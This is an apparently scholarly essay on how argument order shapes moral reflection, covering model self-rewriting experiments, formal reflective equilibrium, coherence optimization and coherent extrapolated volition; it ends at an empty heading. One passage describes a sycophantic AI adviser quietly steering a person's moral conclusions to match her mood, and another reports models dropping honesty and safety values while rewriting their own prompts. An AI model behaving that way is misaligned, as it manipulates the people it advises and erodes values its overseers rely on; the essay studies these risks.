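A score of zero would not rule out path dependence either. The urn meets the Bayesian standard perfectly, because nobody can predict whether its white share will rise or fall, yet the first draw has a permanent effect. Models in the experiment also couldn't search for outside evidence, which He and colleagues leave to future work. An urn-like process would be most likely to appear during that kind of search.

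### Models left to reflect on their own values

The longest reflections are in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each round, a model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Stroganov did 54 runs, asking the model to make itself better in some and happier in others, and leaving the goal open in the rest.

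Whether the reflection ended depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, after about three rounds on average. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended another of its runs to 101 rounds, it still hadn't finished. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the first version in most runs of every model. Other values appeared and disappeared between versions. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after including it earlier.

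On average, two final prompts by the same model shared 59 percent of the value terms used in either, compared with 48 percent for two prompts by different models. For five models, the final prompts were also closer to the model's own answers about its values, given without any rewriting, than to any other model's answers. (Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this comparison.) Each model's reflection thus seems to stay near a particular set of values, which would limit how far early differences could grow. But runs of the same model still differed considerably, given that they all began with the same empty prompt. Some of these differences may come from the three different goals.

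Gemini 3 Pro showed a pattern that neither calculation predicts. When it was trying to become happier, it gave itself a persona, criticized that persona in a later round and replaced it. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry doesn't grow, and then the Gardener with the Resonator because a gardener has to manage things. In one run, the main personas came back every four or five rounds. The outcome of such a cycle depends on when somebody stops it, and further reflection doesn't change that.

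Wording can change more than values do. Stroganov had GPT-4o compare answers written under successive versions of its prompt, showing it each pair in both orders. In all 20 comparisons, its preference flipped when the order was reversed, so it could not reliably tell the versions apart. Rewriting the prompt a hundred times may have made little difference to what the model would do.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) examined long dialogues between two speakers played by the same model, and mapped the messages by similarity. Each model's dialogues began in one region and ended in another, and the endpoints from different seeds clustered by model, with some overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two other models drifted into spiritual or symbolic language in the first half and stayed there. If moral deliberation worked in the same way, the dialogues would converge and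 early differences would fade, but through drift rather than argument. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a reflection has gone well. The map also shows only how similar the text is, so dialogues that end close together could still reach opposite verdicts.

### An experiment that would separate the patterns

None of these studies gives a model the same reasons in two orders and follows both versions through a long reflection. An experiment could do this with dilemmas where the order of the first two reasons is known to change the model's confidence, and then continue the reflection in two ways.

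In one condition, the researchers would give both versions the same forty further considerations in the same order and record the model's confidence after every five. If each consideration moves the model's view toward the side it supports, the gap should shrink by a constant factor with each one. The researchers could then reverse the last two considerations, one for and one against. With w = 0.3, this should produce a new gap of 0.18, as large as the original, however long the reflection has lasted.

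In the other condition, the model would start with a single reason, for or against, and find the rest itself, by choosing from a shared library or writing its own. If its early view affects which reasons it finds, the gap should persist and the two versions should collect different reasons. The researchers would then give each version the reasons that only the other had found. If the gap closed, the search had caused it, and if the gap remained, the early reason had changed how the model weighs the others.

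Both conditions need many runs because a model's answers vary even when nothing changes. A gap of 0.18 equals 9 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If the researchers recorded only verdicts, and confidence equaled the chance of a favorable verdict, they would need about 480 runs in each order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. They would need fewer runs if they recorded confidence directly and it varied less than the verdicts.

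The result would also indicate which remedy to try. Weighing the whole list again at the end can correct a view that depends on the latest considerations. A biased search requires a different method, such as making the model look equally hard for reasons on both sides. That method works only if the model then judges how strong the reasons are, because if it had to find one reason against for every reason in favor and only counted them, every question would end in a tie.

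## Reflective equilibrium carried out with a model

An early order effect would matter less if the person reflecting could go back and undo it. Reflective equilibrium allows this, because every view stays open to revision until the whole set fits together. A language model could help with this process or attempt it alone. Whether the process removes order effects depends on the rules for revising views.

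### From Goodman to Rawls

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies the rules of logic and induction. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Rawls gave the method its name and brought it into ethics.

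In Rawls's version, a person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she made calmly, with enough information and nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes one and checks the fit again, until the two agree. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, takes an example from Rawls. The principle that the majority's will is always just may seem plausible, but it conflicts with the firm judgment that a majority may not override anyone's freedom of conscience. Rawls keeps the judgment and revises the principle.

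In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her existing judgments with only minor corrections. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of her judgments may change. Ideally she would consider every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes, he also accepted that the "course of reflection itself" may affect which principles she settles on.

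### Three views that conflict

Suppose someone is inclined to accept three views:

(a) You must ruin an expensive suit if that is the only way to save a drowning child.

(b) You may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.

(c) There is no moral difference between the two cases.

Any two of these views rule out the third. Peter Singer, for example, keeps (a) and (c) and rejects (b) in his argument for donating. Suppose she accepts each view as she encounters it, unless it conflicts with what she already accepts.

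| Order of arrival | View rejected | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (c) | The two cases differ morally |
| b, a, c | (c) | The two cases differ morally |
| a, c, b | (b) | She must donate |
| c, a, b | (b) | She must donate |
| b, c, a | (a) | She may let the child drown |
| c, b, a | (a) | She may let the child drown |

The six orders lead to three end states. Each is consistent, so she finds no reason in it to revise further. If she instead always accepts the newest view and drops the oldest when they conflict, there are still three end states, but she loses the first view rather than the last.

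Counterbalancing fails here too, at least in its simplest form. Each view survives in four of the six orders, so if she went through all six and took a majority vote on each view, she would accept all three and return to the original contradiction.

A more sensible rule is to consider all three together and give up the one she is least sure of. If her confidence in (a), (b) and (c) is 9, 6 and 7 out of 10, she gives up (b), whatever the order. But the outcome now depends on these ratings. Someone with 7 for (b) and 6 for (c) would give up (c) instead, and someone equally confident in all three would have no basis for choosing.

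Order can also affect the weights. Suppose the view she considers last gains two points because it is fresh in her mind. When (b) comes last, it rises to 8 and she gives up (c). In the other four orders, she still gives up (b). Weighing everything at once therefore removes the order effect only if the order has not already influenced her confidence. Even professional philosophers' ratings of cases depended on which case they read first.

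### A model that a computer can run

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can follow. An agent has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. The value of this combination is

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of the initial commitments survive. The three weights add up to 1, and the paper's main examples use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The agent chooses the theory that gives the highest value for its current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest value for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations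 and every change raises the value.

All the possible commitments and principles are available from the beginning, so the model cannot show what happens when considerations arrive in sequence. But the end state can still depend on the steps taken to reach it. In one example, the agent starts with five commitments. One principle implies the first three and another implies the last three, but the two principles contradict each other. At the first step, two theories tie for the highest value, the program picks one at random, and the agent ends up with the chosen theory's principle. When Beisbart and colleagues replaced one of the five commitments with its opposite, the tie disappeared and there was a single best outcome.

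Their formulas give a similar result for the drowning child. With the same weights, three theories tie at the first step, one for each pair of views. The program picks a pair at random, and the agent keeps that pair and rejects the third view, so which view it rejects depends on chance rather than, as before, on the order in which the views arrived.

The order of revision also matters. Beisbart and colleagues let the agent start with any theory, and the choice doesn't affect the result because the agent replaces that theory immediately. If the agent instead revised its commitments first, a starting theory made up of (a) and (c) would lead it to reject (b) and then stop. In that version of the model, someone who learns a theory before examining her own judgments would keep the theory.

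By the model's own measure, holding one view and taking no position on the other two has a value of 0.956, while each of the three pairs has a value of 0.928. The agent cannot move from a pair to a single view, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. This ranking also depends on the weights, since the single view scores higher than a pair only when systematicity counts more than three times as much as faithfulness.

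Beisbart and colleagues also ran their model from 500 random starting points, and 95 percent of the time it reached a best possible outcome by its own standard. When they varied the weights instead, it did so 88 percent of the time. These figures don't show that the outcome is unique, since several outcomes can tie for best, and the conditions for uniqueness remain an open question. Beisbart and colleagues raise the possibility of following every branch of a tie instead of choosing one at random. This would be equivalent to running every order, and it would reveal all three pairs in the drowning-child example.

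The model does limit drift. Faithfulness is measured against the agent's original commitments, not those of the previous step, so a long series of small changes reduces faithfulness as much as one large change with the same result. Armstrong's imagined chain of future selves has no such limit, because each self is compared only with the one before.

### From confidence to acceptance

A probabilistic version of reflective equilibrium defines only the end state, not the process of reaching it. It treats judgments as degrees of confidence. The person considers every complete theory of the subject, finds the one she thinks most probable, and accepts whatever follows from it, even if she gives that theory a probability below one half.

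There are seven consistent ways to accept or reject the three views about the suit. Suppose she gives 40 percent probability to accepting (a) and (b) and rejecting (c), 35 percent to accepting (a) and (c) and rejecting (b), and 5 percent to each of the other five. She then accepts the first combination, the most probable one. This rule gives the same answer for the same probabilities, however she arrived at them.

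But a small order effect on her probabilities can still change what she accepts. If hearing the views in a different order moves three percentage points from the first combination to the second, the figures become 37 and 38 percent, and she now concludes that she must donate. Someone who saw only the accepted theory would not know how close the decision was.

Reaching a shared equilibrium is harder still. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even under many constraints on how the agents deliberated. A proposal to extrapolate a group's values therefore cannot assume that the members will agree once each has made their own views consistent.

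### Alignment training as reflective equilibrium

Brophy argues that developers already use something like wide reflective equilibrium to train language models. They start from messy human judgments, filter them, propose principles, test the resulting model and adjust it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. In Brophy's view, such methods often change the model's answers to fit the principles but don't change the principles when they conflict with firm judgments about cases.

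Brophy's argument is conceptual, so it leaves open how much the order of cases would matter. Order would have more influence if the principles could be revised. While they are fixed, the order of test cases can affect how a model applies them but not their content. A team that could revise the principles in response to hard cases might add a duty to donate if it began with (a) and (c), or an exception for distant strangers if it began with (a) and (b). Developers could test for this by giving two teams the same cases in different orders and comparing the principles they end up with.

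An earlier project applied the idea directly to a model's beliefs. Betz and Richardson (2022) point out that combining several people's views can produce a contradiction even when each person is consistent. The three views about the suit are an example. Suppose a third of the people whose writing a model learns from reject (a), a third reject (b) and a third reject (c), and each group accepts the other two views. Each view then has a two-thirds majority, and a model that follows the majority on each will accept all three.

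Betz and Richardson developed a method, inspired by reflective equilibrium, in which a language model trains on its own judgments. The training reduced such contradictions, and the model eventually settled on a new set of beliefs. But a model that keeps (a) and (b) is as consistent as one that keeps (a) and (c), so the reduction is not evidence that the model would have settled on the same beliefs if it had trained on the judgments in a different order. Testing that would require repeating the training with the order changed.

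### Coherence optimization

The most developed account of this kind is by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They want to explain how language models can become more accurate without anyone telling them the right answers. Their explanation is that several existing methods look, exactly or roughly, for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole. They see this as a version of reflective equilibrium that works on real language models. For answers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on to a list of questions,

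coherence = log₂ P(x₁) + log₂ P(x₂ given x₁) + log₂ P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) + …

In one of their examples, there is a 30 percent chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent is split equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, which pair mustard or some other sauce on the burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries, at 17.5 percent each. A model that chose the burger sauce first would reject mayonnaise, at 30 percent, because mustard has 35. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, and so the most coherent. Answering questions one at a time can therefore miss the best overall set of answers, and so can accepting moral views one at a time.

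The definition makes sense only if the sum is the same whichever question comes first. That holds for a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is only roughly true of language models, because a prompt has to list earlier answers in some order and the order of training data affects what a model learns. They expect the error to be small when the examples are well mixed, but how large it can get is an open question. Their main experiments use math problems and don't vary the order.

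To find coherent answers, the method starts with an answer to every question. It then repeatedly picks a question at random and has the model answer it again in light of all its other current answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the starting answers stop mattering if this continues long enough. This result is more encouraging for path independence than the formal models of reflective equilibrium are, but the process can take a very long time.

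The suit example shows why. Suppose the probabilities are 40, 35 and 5 percent, as before, and the model currently accepts (a) and (b) and rejects (c). Each time it reconsiders (b), the odds of keeping it are 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. If it drops (b), it will probably accept (c) the next time it considers (c), and so arrive at the duty to donate. At these odds, it will move between the two positions fairly often.

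However, the method also has a setting, β, that favors the most coherent answers by raising every probability to a power. With β = 4, the odds of keeping (b) become 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1. A very long run would still spend about 63 percent of its time in the first position and 37 percent in the second, but a run of a few hundred steps will probably end where it began. Raising β therefore makes the answers depend more on the starting point.

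Qiu and colleagues ran into this kind of problem in early trials, when the model sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but inaccurate answers. They suspect the process was amplifying noise from the first rounds. They made it more stable by generating about half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the model's current answers. With this change, a small Llama model's average accuracy on sets of 100 math problems rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds.

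It is unclear how far this success would carry over to ethics. According to the theory, coherence improves accuracy if the model's initial probabilities are close to the truth. On moral questions, those probabilities come largely from what people have written, and if most writers share a mistake, the most coherent set of answers may well include it. Researchers could at least test for path dependence by starting the process from opposite moral answers and checking whether the results converge.

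### Coherent but wrong

Critics have long made a similar complaint about reflective equilibrium itself. Someone could sincerely and confidently judge that killing at random is morally required, and the standard version of the method would let that judgment in. Principles that fit this judgment would be terrible even though they were coherent. Defenders reply that the method is supposed to correct bad judgments during reflection, not screen them out beforehand. They compare someone whose commitment survives every argument against it to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. This comparison explains why the method isn't uniquely at fault, but it does little to reassure anyone who has to rely on the result.

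The usual answer to the problem of several equilibria is that wide reflection narrows the options. In the suit example, a person would ask why distance might matter, whether her donation would really save a child, and how much morality can demand of her. Some of her answers may favor one pair of views over another, but those answers need independent support. If her only reason for thinking that distance matters is that it lets her keep (b), her theory adds nothing to her original judgment. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore requires background theories to rest partly on judgments other than the ones they are meant to support.

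In practice, order can also affect the outcome of wide reflection in more ways. Nobody can consider every argument, so the outcome depends on which ones a person finds, and her current view may influence where she looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that psychology could be one of the background theories, so that a person who knows about order and framing effects can compensate for them. But she could know that these effects exist and still not know how much they changed her view, or what she would have thought without them.

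Brophy replies that people can compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their simplicity, scope and how much they explain. This helps when one equilibrium is better in every respect. But a duty to donate is simpler than a morality with an exception for distance, while departing further from what most people believe. Choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give simplicity and how much to give fit with existing beliefs, as Beisbart and colleagues had to do.

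Pluralists accept that several equilibria may be equally justified. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision at each point. If neither did, both views may be justified, and that judgment is still objective. This approach works well for two people who began with different convictions. It is less satisfying when the same person would have reached either view depending on which case she heard first, because the two routes then differ only in their order and neither contains a better decision. She could reasonably regard both views as open to her, but she won't know the second one exists unless somebody tries the other route.

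### Adviser or sole reasoner

A model that advises a person influences the course of her reflection even if it never argues for a conclusion, because it chooses which cases to raise, when to raise them and which conflicts to point out. If she follows the simple rule of rejecting any new view that conflicts with those she already holds, the adviser determines which view she gives up by choosing which to mention last. Real people revise more flexibly, but an adviser also chooses what to leave out. If nobody raises (c), she may hold (a) and (b) for the rest of her life without noticing a problem.

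Some sequencing is legitimate. In *Directed reflective equilibrium*, Slavny and colleagues (2021) argue that different types of hypothetical cases serve different purposes and should come in a particular order. For example, a simple case may help someone understand a complicated one. In terms of the rough test for order effects, the person can then state what the sequence added. But the same sequence can also favor a conclusion, so an adviser that uses it should check whether other reasonable sequences lead to the same conclusion.

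Sycophancy is harder to detect in this setting than in ordinary advice. A sycophantic model might suggest that distance matters after all if the person seems reluctant to donate, or that (b) was never plausible if she seems guilty about the suit. Either suggestion resolves the conflict, so we couldn't tell from the consistency of her final views that the model had just followed her mood.

A better adviser would record her confidence in each view before the discussion, show her all three together, and explain what she would have to accept if she gave up each one. Asking for her confidence again at the end would show how much the conversation had changed her views, but not whether a different order would have led her to different ones. She could not find out by repeating the conversation, because she would remember the first one.

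A model that reflects alone can start again with no memory of the previous attempt, so it can try every order of a short list of cases and a sample of orders of a long one. But the judgments it brings into equilibrium are then its own. In Rawls's method, a principle counts only if it convinces the person reflecting, and no person has been convinced when a model works through the cases by itself. Developers could have the model start from people's judgments, as some philosophers do with survey data. The survey would then have to counterbalance the order of its cases, or its order effects would become part of the model's starting point.

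The people concerned would also have to review the model's results. If two thirds of the runs ended in a duty to donate and a third in an exception for distance, they would need to see both outcomes, with the reasons for each, before deciding which view to accept.

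## Coherent extrapolated volition and the objection from argument order

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to capture what people would want after learning and growing more than they can now imagine. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI. People can review the results of a model's reflection only if they can follow its reasons, and they may be unable to follow reasoning that goes this far. Yudkowsky expected some extrapolated wishes to have several possible outcomes, and he gave the AI rules for such cases. The objection from argument order is that most important questions could have several possible outcomes.

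### From decisions to volition

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and must work out what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of study, during which he would face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thought that versions of Fred in different branches of a quantum universe would probably write different AIs, so his proposal accepted some path dependence from the start.

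CEV extends this from Fred to humanity. The AI works out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The wish to be a better person can overturn a decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but the AI detects that Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

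The AI also has to extrapolate people together, because nobody develops in isolation. People's own wishes determine which of their desires count, and the procedure can rewrite itself if they would prefer a different one.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for how weak a basis for action an extrapolated wish can be.

| | What it measures | Example |
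|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is, or how many outcomes are probable | A 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Wanting a banana only as long as you don't have one |
| Distance | How hard the wish would be to explain to your present self | From "I agree" to blank incomprehension |

An order effect in someone's reflection would show up as spread. If the dollar-store shopper ended up in favor of buying under 60 percent of the possible argument orders and against it under 40 percent, her extrapolated wish would have two probable outcomes. The wish need not be muddled, because each version of her could hold a consistent set of views.

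The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity can offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Steering humanity toward a narrow range of futures requires more agreement than ruling that range out. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

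If spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. In a later statement quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that the word "coherent" doesn't imply that a person's extrapolated wishes will be coherent, but that the AI should act only on the parts that are. Where reflection could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the decision to people.

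### The objection

In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essays about metaethics, Marcello Herreshoff objected that there was no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent. Small influences, such as a person's mood when she first hears an argument, could affect which arguments she comes to trust, and those arguments then affect how she receives the next ones.

More knowledge does not obviously remove order effects. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) pointed out that a human brain can't hold everything there is to know, so the AI has to choose what to tell the person and in what order. A hundred true, heartwarming stories might make the commenter care more about others, while a hundred true stories of people mistreating each other might have the opposite effect.

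A defender of CEV could reply that some ways of extrapolating a person are better than others, and that the AI should use the best one. But it is hard to say what makes one the best. If values are whatever a person would hold after ideal reflection, there is no independent truth about values to test the reflection against. Full information doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a firm intuition. The person's present views about good reflection may be mistaken or conflict with each other. Her improved self's views can't settle the question either, because the AI would first have to decide how to improve her. Her approval afterward would also be a weak test, since almost any process, including brainwashing, could produce a person who approves of what was done to her.

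Armstrong's chain of future selves shows why approval at every step is not enough. The first three selves extend their concern from other people to animals. Armstrong 4 thinks the boundary of sentience is arbitrary and includes all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life and decides to value everything worthwhile, and Armstrong 6 finds some beauty in everything. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, and he concludes that he should try to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis. The real Armstrong doesn't think these values deserve any credit for having grown out of his own, because torture could make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

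These arguments make a stronger objection together than any of them does alone. The order in which a person considers arguments influences which values she ends up with, and nothing independent of her shows which order is right. Her approval of the result doesn't show it either, because she would have approved of a different result after a different order.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two calculators. One works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks human morality is like the first calculator because the question to be answered is fixed. On his view, arguments can change a person's values, and even her standards for arguments, but all of this grows from one starting point. But if one starting point can grow into several incompatible sets of values, the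 extrapolation starts to resemble the second calculator, since whatever order of arguments the AI uses produces a person who endorses the answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a comment whether this view implies that someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change, or that she was wrong at one of the two times. Order dependence makes the question harder because two versions of her could start from the same views, hear the same arguments in different orders and end up disagreeing. Each would say that the other had made the mistake.

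### Holding back where the orders disagree

The most direct reply is that Yudkowsky's proposal already covers this case. If the order of the arguments changes someone's conclusion, that conclusion has what he calls "spread", and under his rules the AI should be reluctant to act on it.

However, the AI will detect the spread only if it tries different argument orders. If it always presented arguments in alphabetical order, it would get the same answer every time, and the wish would seem perfectly predictable. The designers would have to define spread as variation across many orders, and then decide which orders to include. Hearing one side in full and having to make a promise before hearing the other is probably a bad way to reflect, but excluding that order already requires a judgment about what good reflection is.

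The AI could ask which orders Fred himself would accept. If his answer also depended on order, it could include every order that some version of him accepts. It could not then require a conclusion to hold in all of them. A conclusion that holds in 99 percent of orders would pass a test of ten random orders 90 percent of the time, but a test of a hundred only 37 percent. A threshold such as 95 percent of orders would be more practical, and would fit Yudkowsky's view that spread is a matter of degree.

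The rules are also provisional. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky came to think that the rules about agreement and influence might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct. He wanted a strong enough result to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. But if an order effect influenced the first rewrite, every later step would use a procedure partly shaped by that effect.

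Holding back can also do harm, since someone may die of a disease while the AI waits for people to agree on an experimental cure. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" depends on how much of the future an act would rule out, so rewording "Should we allow this?" as "Should we prevent this?" ought to make no difference. But applying the rule requires a way to measure how narrow a range of futures is, and he doesn't provide one.

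### How much agreement would remain

The trolley experiments give a rough idea of what might be left after the AI discards conclusions that depend on order. In the 2015 experiment, people on average rated pushing the man as bad in both orders, but they rated flipping the switch as slightly good in one order and slightly bad in the other. If these were extrapolated views, the AI would have a clear prohibition on pushing people in front of boxcars, which is the kind of conclusion that needs the least agreement, and no guidance about the switch.

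The results are less reassuring on whether the two acts are equally bad. 24 percent of participants rated them the same in one order and 45 percent in the other. Each person saw only one order, so the share whose answer depended on the order could be anywhere from 21 to 69 percent.

| | Fewest people affected by order | Most people affected by order |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the acts the same in both orders | 24% | 0% |
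| Rate them differently in both orders | 55% | 31% |
| Answer depends on order | 21% | 69% |

In the first case, about 70 percent of the people with stable answers agree, which is a clear majority but not strong agreement. In the second case, everyone with stable answers agrees, but they make up less than a third of the participants. Discarding unstable answers can therefore create a consensus that most people don't share. The AI should measure agreement as a share of everyone, including the people whose wishes depend on order.

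Conclusions that rest on many earlier ones are more vulnerable to order effects. Suppose that one conclusion in five depends on order, roughly the rate at which models' verdicts flipped in contestable dilemmas, and that a new conclusion requires five earlier ones to hold. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them depends on order is 33 percent. With ten, it is 11 percent. Real chains of argument may be more stable, because a conclusion can have more than one source of support and many moral questions are easier than those dilemmas. But the general pattern is likely to hold, so agreement should be easiest to find close to people's present views.

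That is a problem for one of CEV's main purposes. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discover which ordinary practices of today will later seem as terrible as slavery does now. Such discoveries may require education and argument that the present self has not yet had, and a longer extrapolation gives order more chances to affect the result. It would help that these discoveries would mostly be reasons to stop a practice, since the AI could require less agreement for a warning than for a new policy. For example, it might start a new policy only if 95 percent of orders agreed, but warn about an old one if 60 percent did. These thresholds are invented, as Yudkowsky gives no numbers, and the outcome would depend on where the designers set them.

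Agreement between people can also be misleading. Because CEV extrapolates people together, they will influence each other, as the models did when they debated Reddit posts in turn. In each of a hundred simulated histories, 95 percent of people might end up agreeing, but on one policy in 60 of the histories and on its opposite in the other 40. Someone who examined a single history would find near-unanimity, and would have to compare it with others to see that early events had determined what people agreed on.

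### Picking one outcome at random

Some defenders of CEV accept that reflection could lead to many different outcomes and think this matters little. They argue that if every reasonable process of reflection leads to a world that people would love compared with the present one, an AI could pick one at random and do very well. Yudkowsky similarly finds it acceptable if different starting procedures lead to different stable results, as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He points out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change the distant future.

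This reply is right that having several answers is not the same as having no answer. A person may be unable to say which of two careers she would choose after long reflection and still know that she would reject certain others. So the objection from order doesn't show that all outcomes are equally good.

But the order has to be drawn at random. For the shopper whose view moves 30 percent of the way toward each new consideration, a random order of fifty reasons for buying and fifty against usually leaves her well short of certainty. Anyone who controls the order can make her almost certain that she should buy by putting all the reasons for buying last, or almost certain that she shouldn't by putting them first. Order dependence is therefore much more dangerous if somebody chooses the order than if it is random. Yudkowsky joked that he would choose the AI's random seeds by rolling thirteen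 dice. A public draw would be a sensible precaution.

The reply also depends on terrible outcomes being rare. If one route in a hundred ended like Armstrong 7, a single draw would carry a 1 percent risk of ending all life. The AI could instead run 21 independent routes and act only on what at least 11 of them support. The chance that 11 or more would end like Armstrong 7 is less than one in a quadrillion. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule of acting only on agreement, so the two replies are stronger together. The AI uses agreement to exclude the terrible outcomes and chance to choose among the rest.

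Even then, a random choice between good worlds may be unfair. One course of reflection might lead people to accept a strong duty to help distant strangers, and another might lead them to think that communities should mostly look after their own. Both resulting worlds could be far better than the present, but the strangers would have good reason to care which one the AI picked.

### When every route leads to the same place

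Neither reply helps if every order of arguments leads to Armstrong 7. All 21 routes would then agree, and the extrapolated wish would have no spread. Armstrong observes that if reflection can end in only a few places, the outcome depends more on the process than on the starting values. Another reader suggested that such convergence might instead mean that objective morality exists. Convergence alone is consistent with both explanations.

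In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky replied that he would show the AI this sequence as an example of how CEV should not work. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step that was. One would have forbidden the first, because wanting "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another saw reasons behind the earlier steps and rejected only the last.

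One safeguard is to limit the total change from the original self, much as the faithfulness term does in the computer model of reflective equilibrium. If each of the six changes moved Armstrong's values 10 points on some scale, a limit of 25 points from the start would stop him after the second. Armstrong similarly thinks his initial values should prevail in any large conflict.

The same limit could block real moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A rule strict enough to stop Armstrong at animals might have stopped the abolitionists too. One of Armstrong's readers argued that the original person should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments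 for it, but going through them could turn him into Armstrong 7.

Yudkowsky's distinction between "yes" and "no" partly answers the objection. The AI could treat a distant conclusion as a reason to keep an option open or to warn people, but make a positive change only after people's present selves understand it. Armstrong 7's plan would fail this test, since ending all life is about as narrow and irreversible a future as anyone could choose. The abolition of slavery would probably pass, because many people in 1800 already understood the case for abolition.

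### Choosing values instead of discovering them

A third reply gives up the idea that people already have extrapolated values to be discovered. On this view, a person's possible future selves are advisers. If one of them has become an egoist after reading a certain novel and another has not, no further fact determines which one she "really" is. She has to decide which adviser to listen to, and her decision partly makes her someone who holds that adviser's values.

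Yudkowsky similarly considers it unlikely that a single grand theory of value is waiting to be discovered, and expects people to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision." If people can only answer a question by deciding it, they can't ask their extrapolated selves for the answer, because those selves would have to decide it too. CEV is meant to extrapolate that process of working things out.

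This is the most satisfying reply for a person thinking about her own life. She never assumed that her advisers would agree, so it isn't a problem for her if two of them differ only because they heard the arguments in different orders. She can judge the lives they recommend by what she cares about now, and trust the advisers less as they become harder to understand. Someone with firm convictions may reasonably defer to them very little, because she has more to lose from a strange result than someone who is still undecided.

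It is less help to an AI that has to act for billions of people, who will choose different advisers and whose choices will sometimes conflict. The AI also needs a policy for the time before they have chosen, so the rule of keeping options open applies again. The choice of advisers can itself depend on the order in which a person meets them. Someone who first talks to the self who gave everything to strangers may find the self who stayed loyal to her friends cold, or the other way around. A system that presented the advisers would need to counterbalance their order.

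The reply changes the meaning of an order effect more than the practical response to it. If values are discovered, an order effect suggests that at least one order of arguments led to a mistake, whereas if people choose their values, it shows where a choice is still open. To leave such choices to people, an AI must identify them, which it can do only by predicting people's order effects accurately.

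### The person and the model

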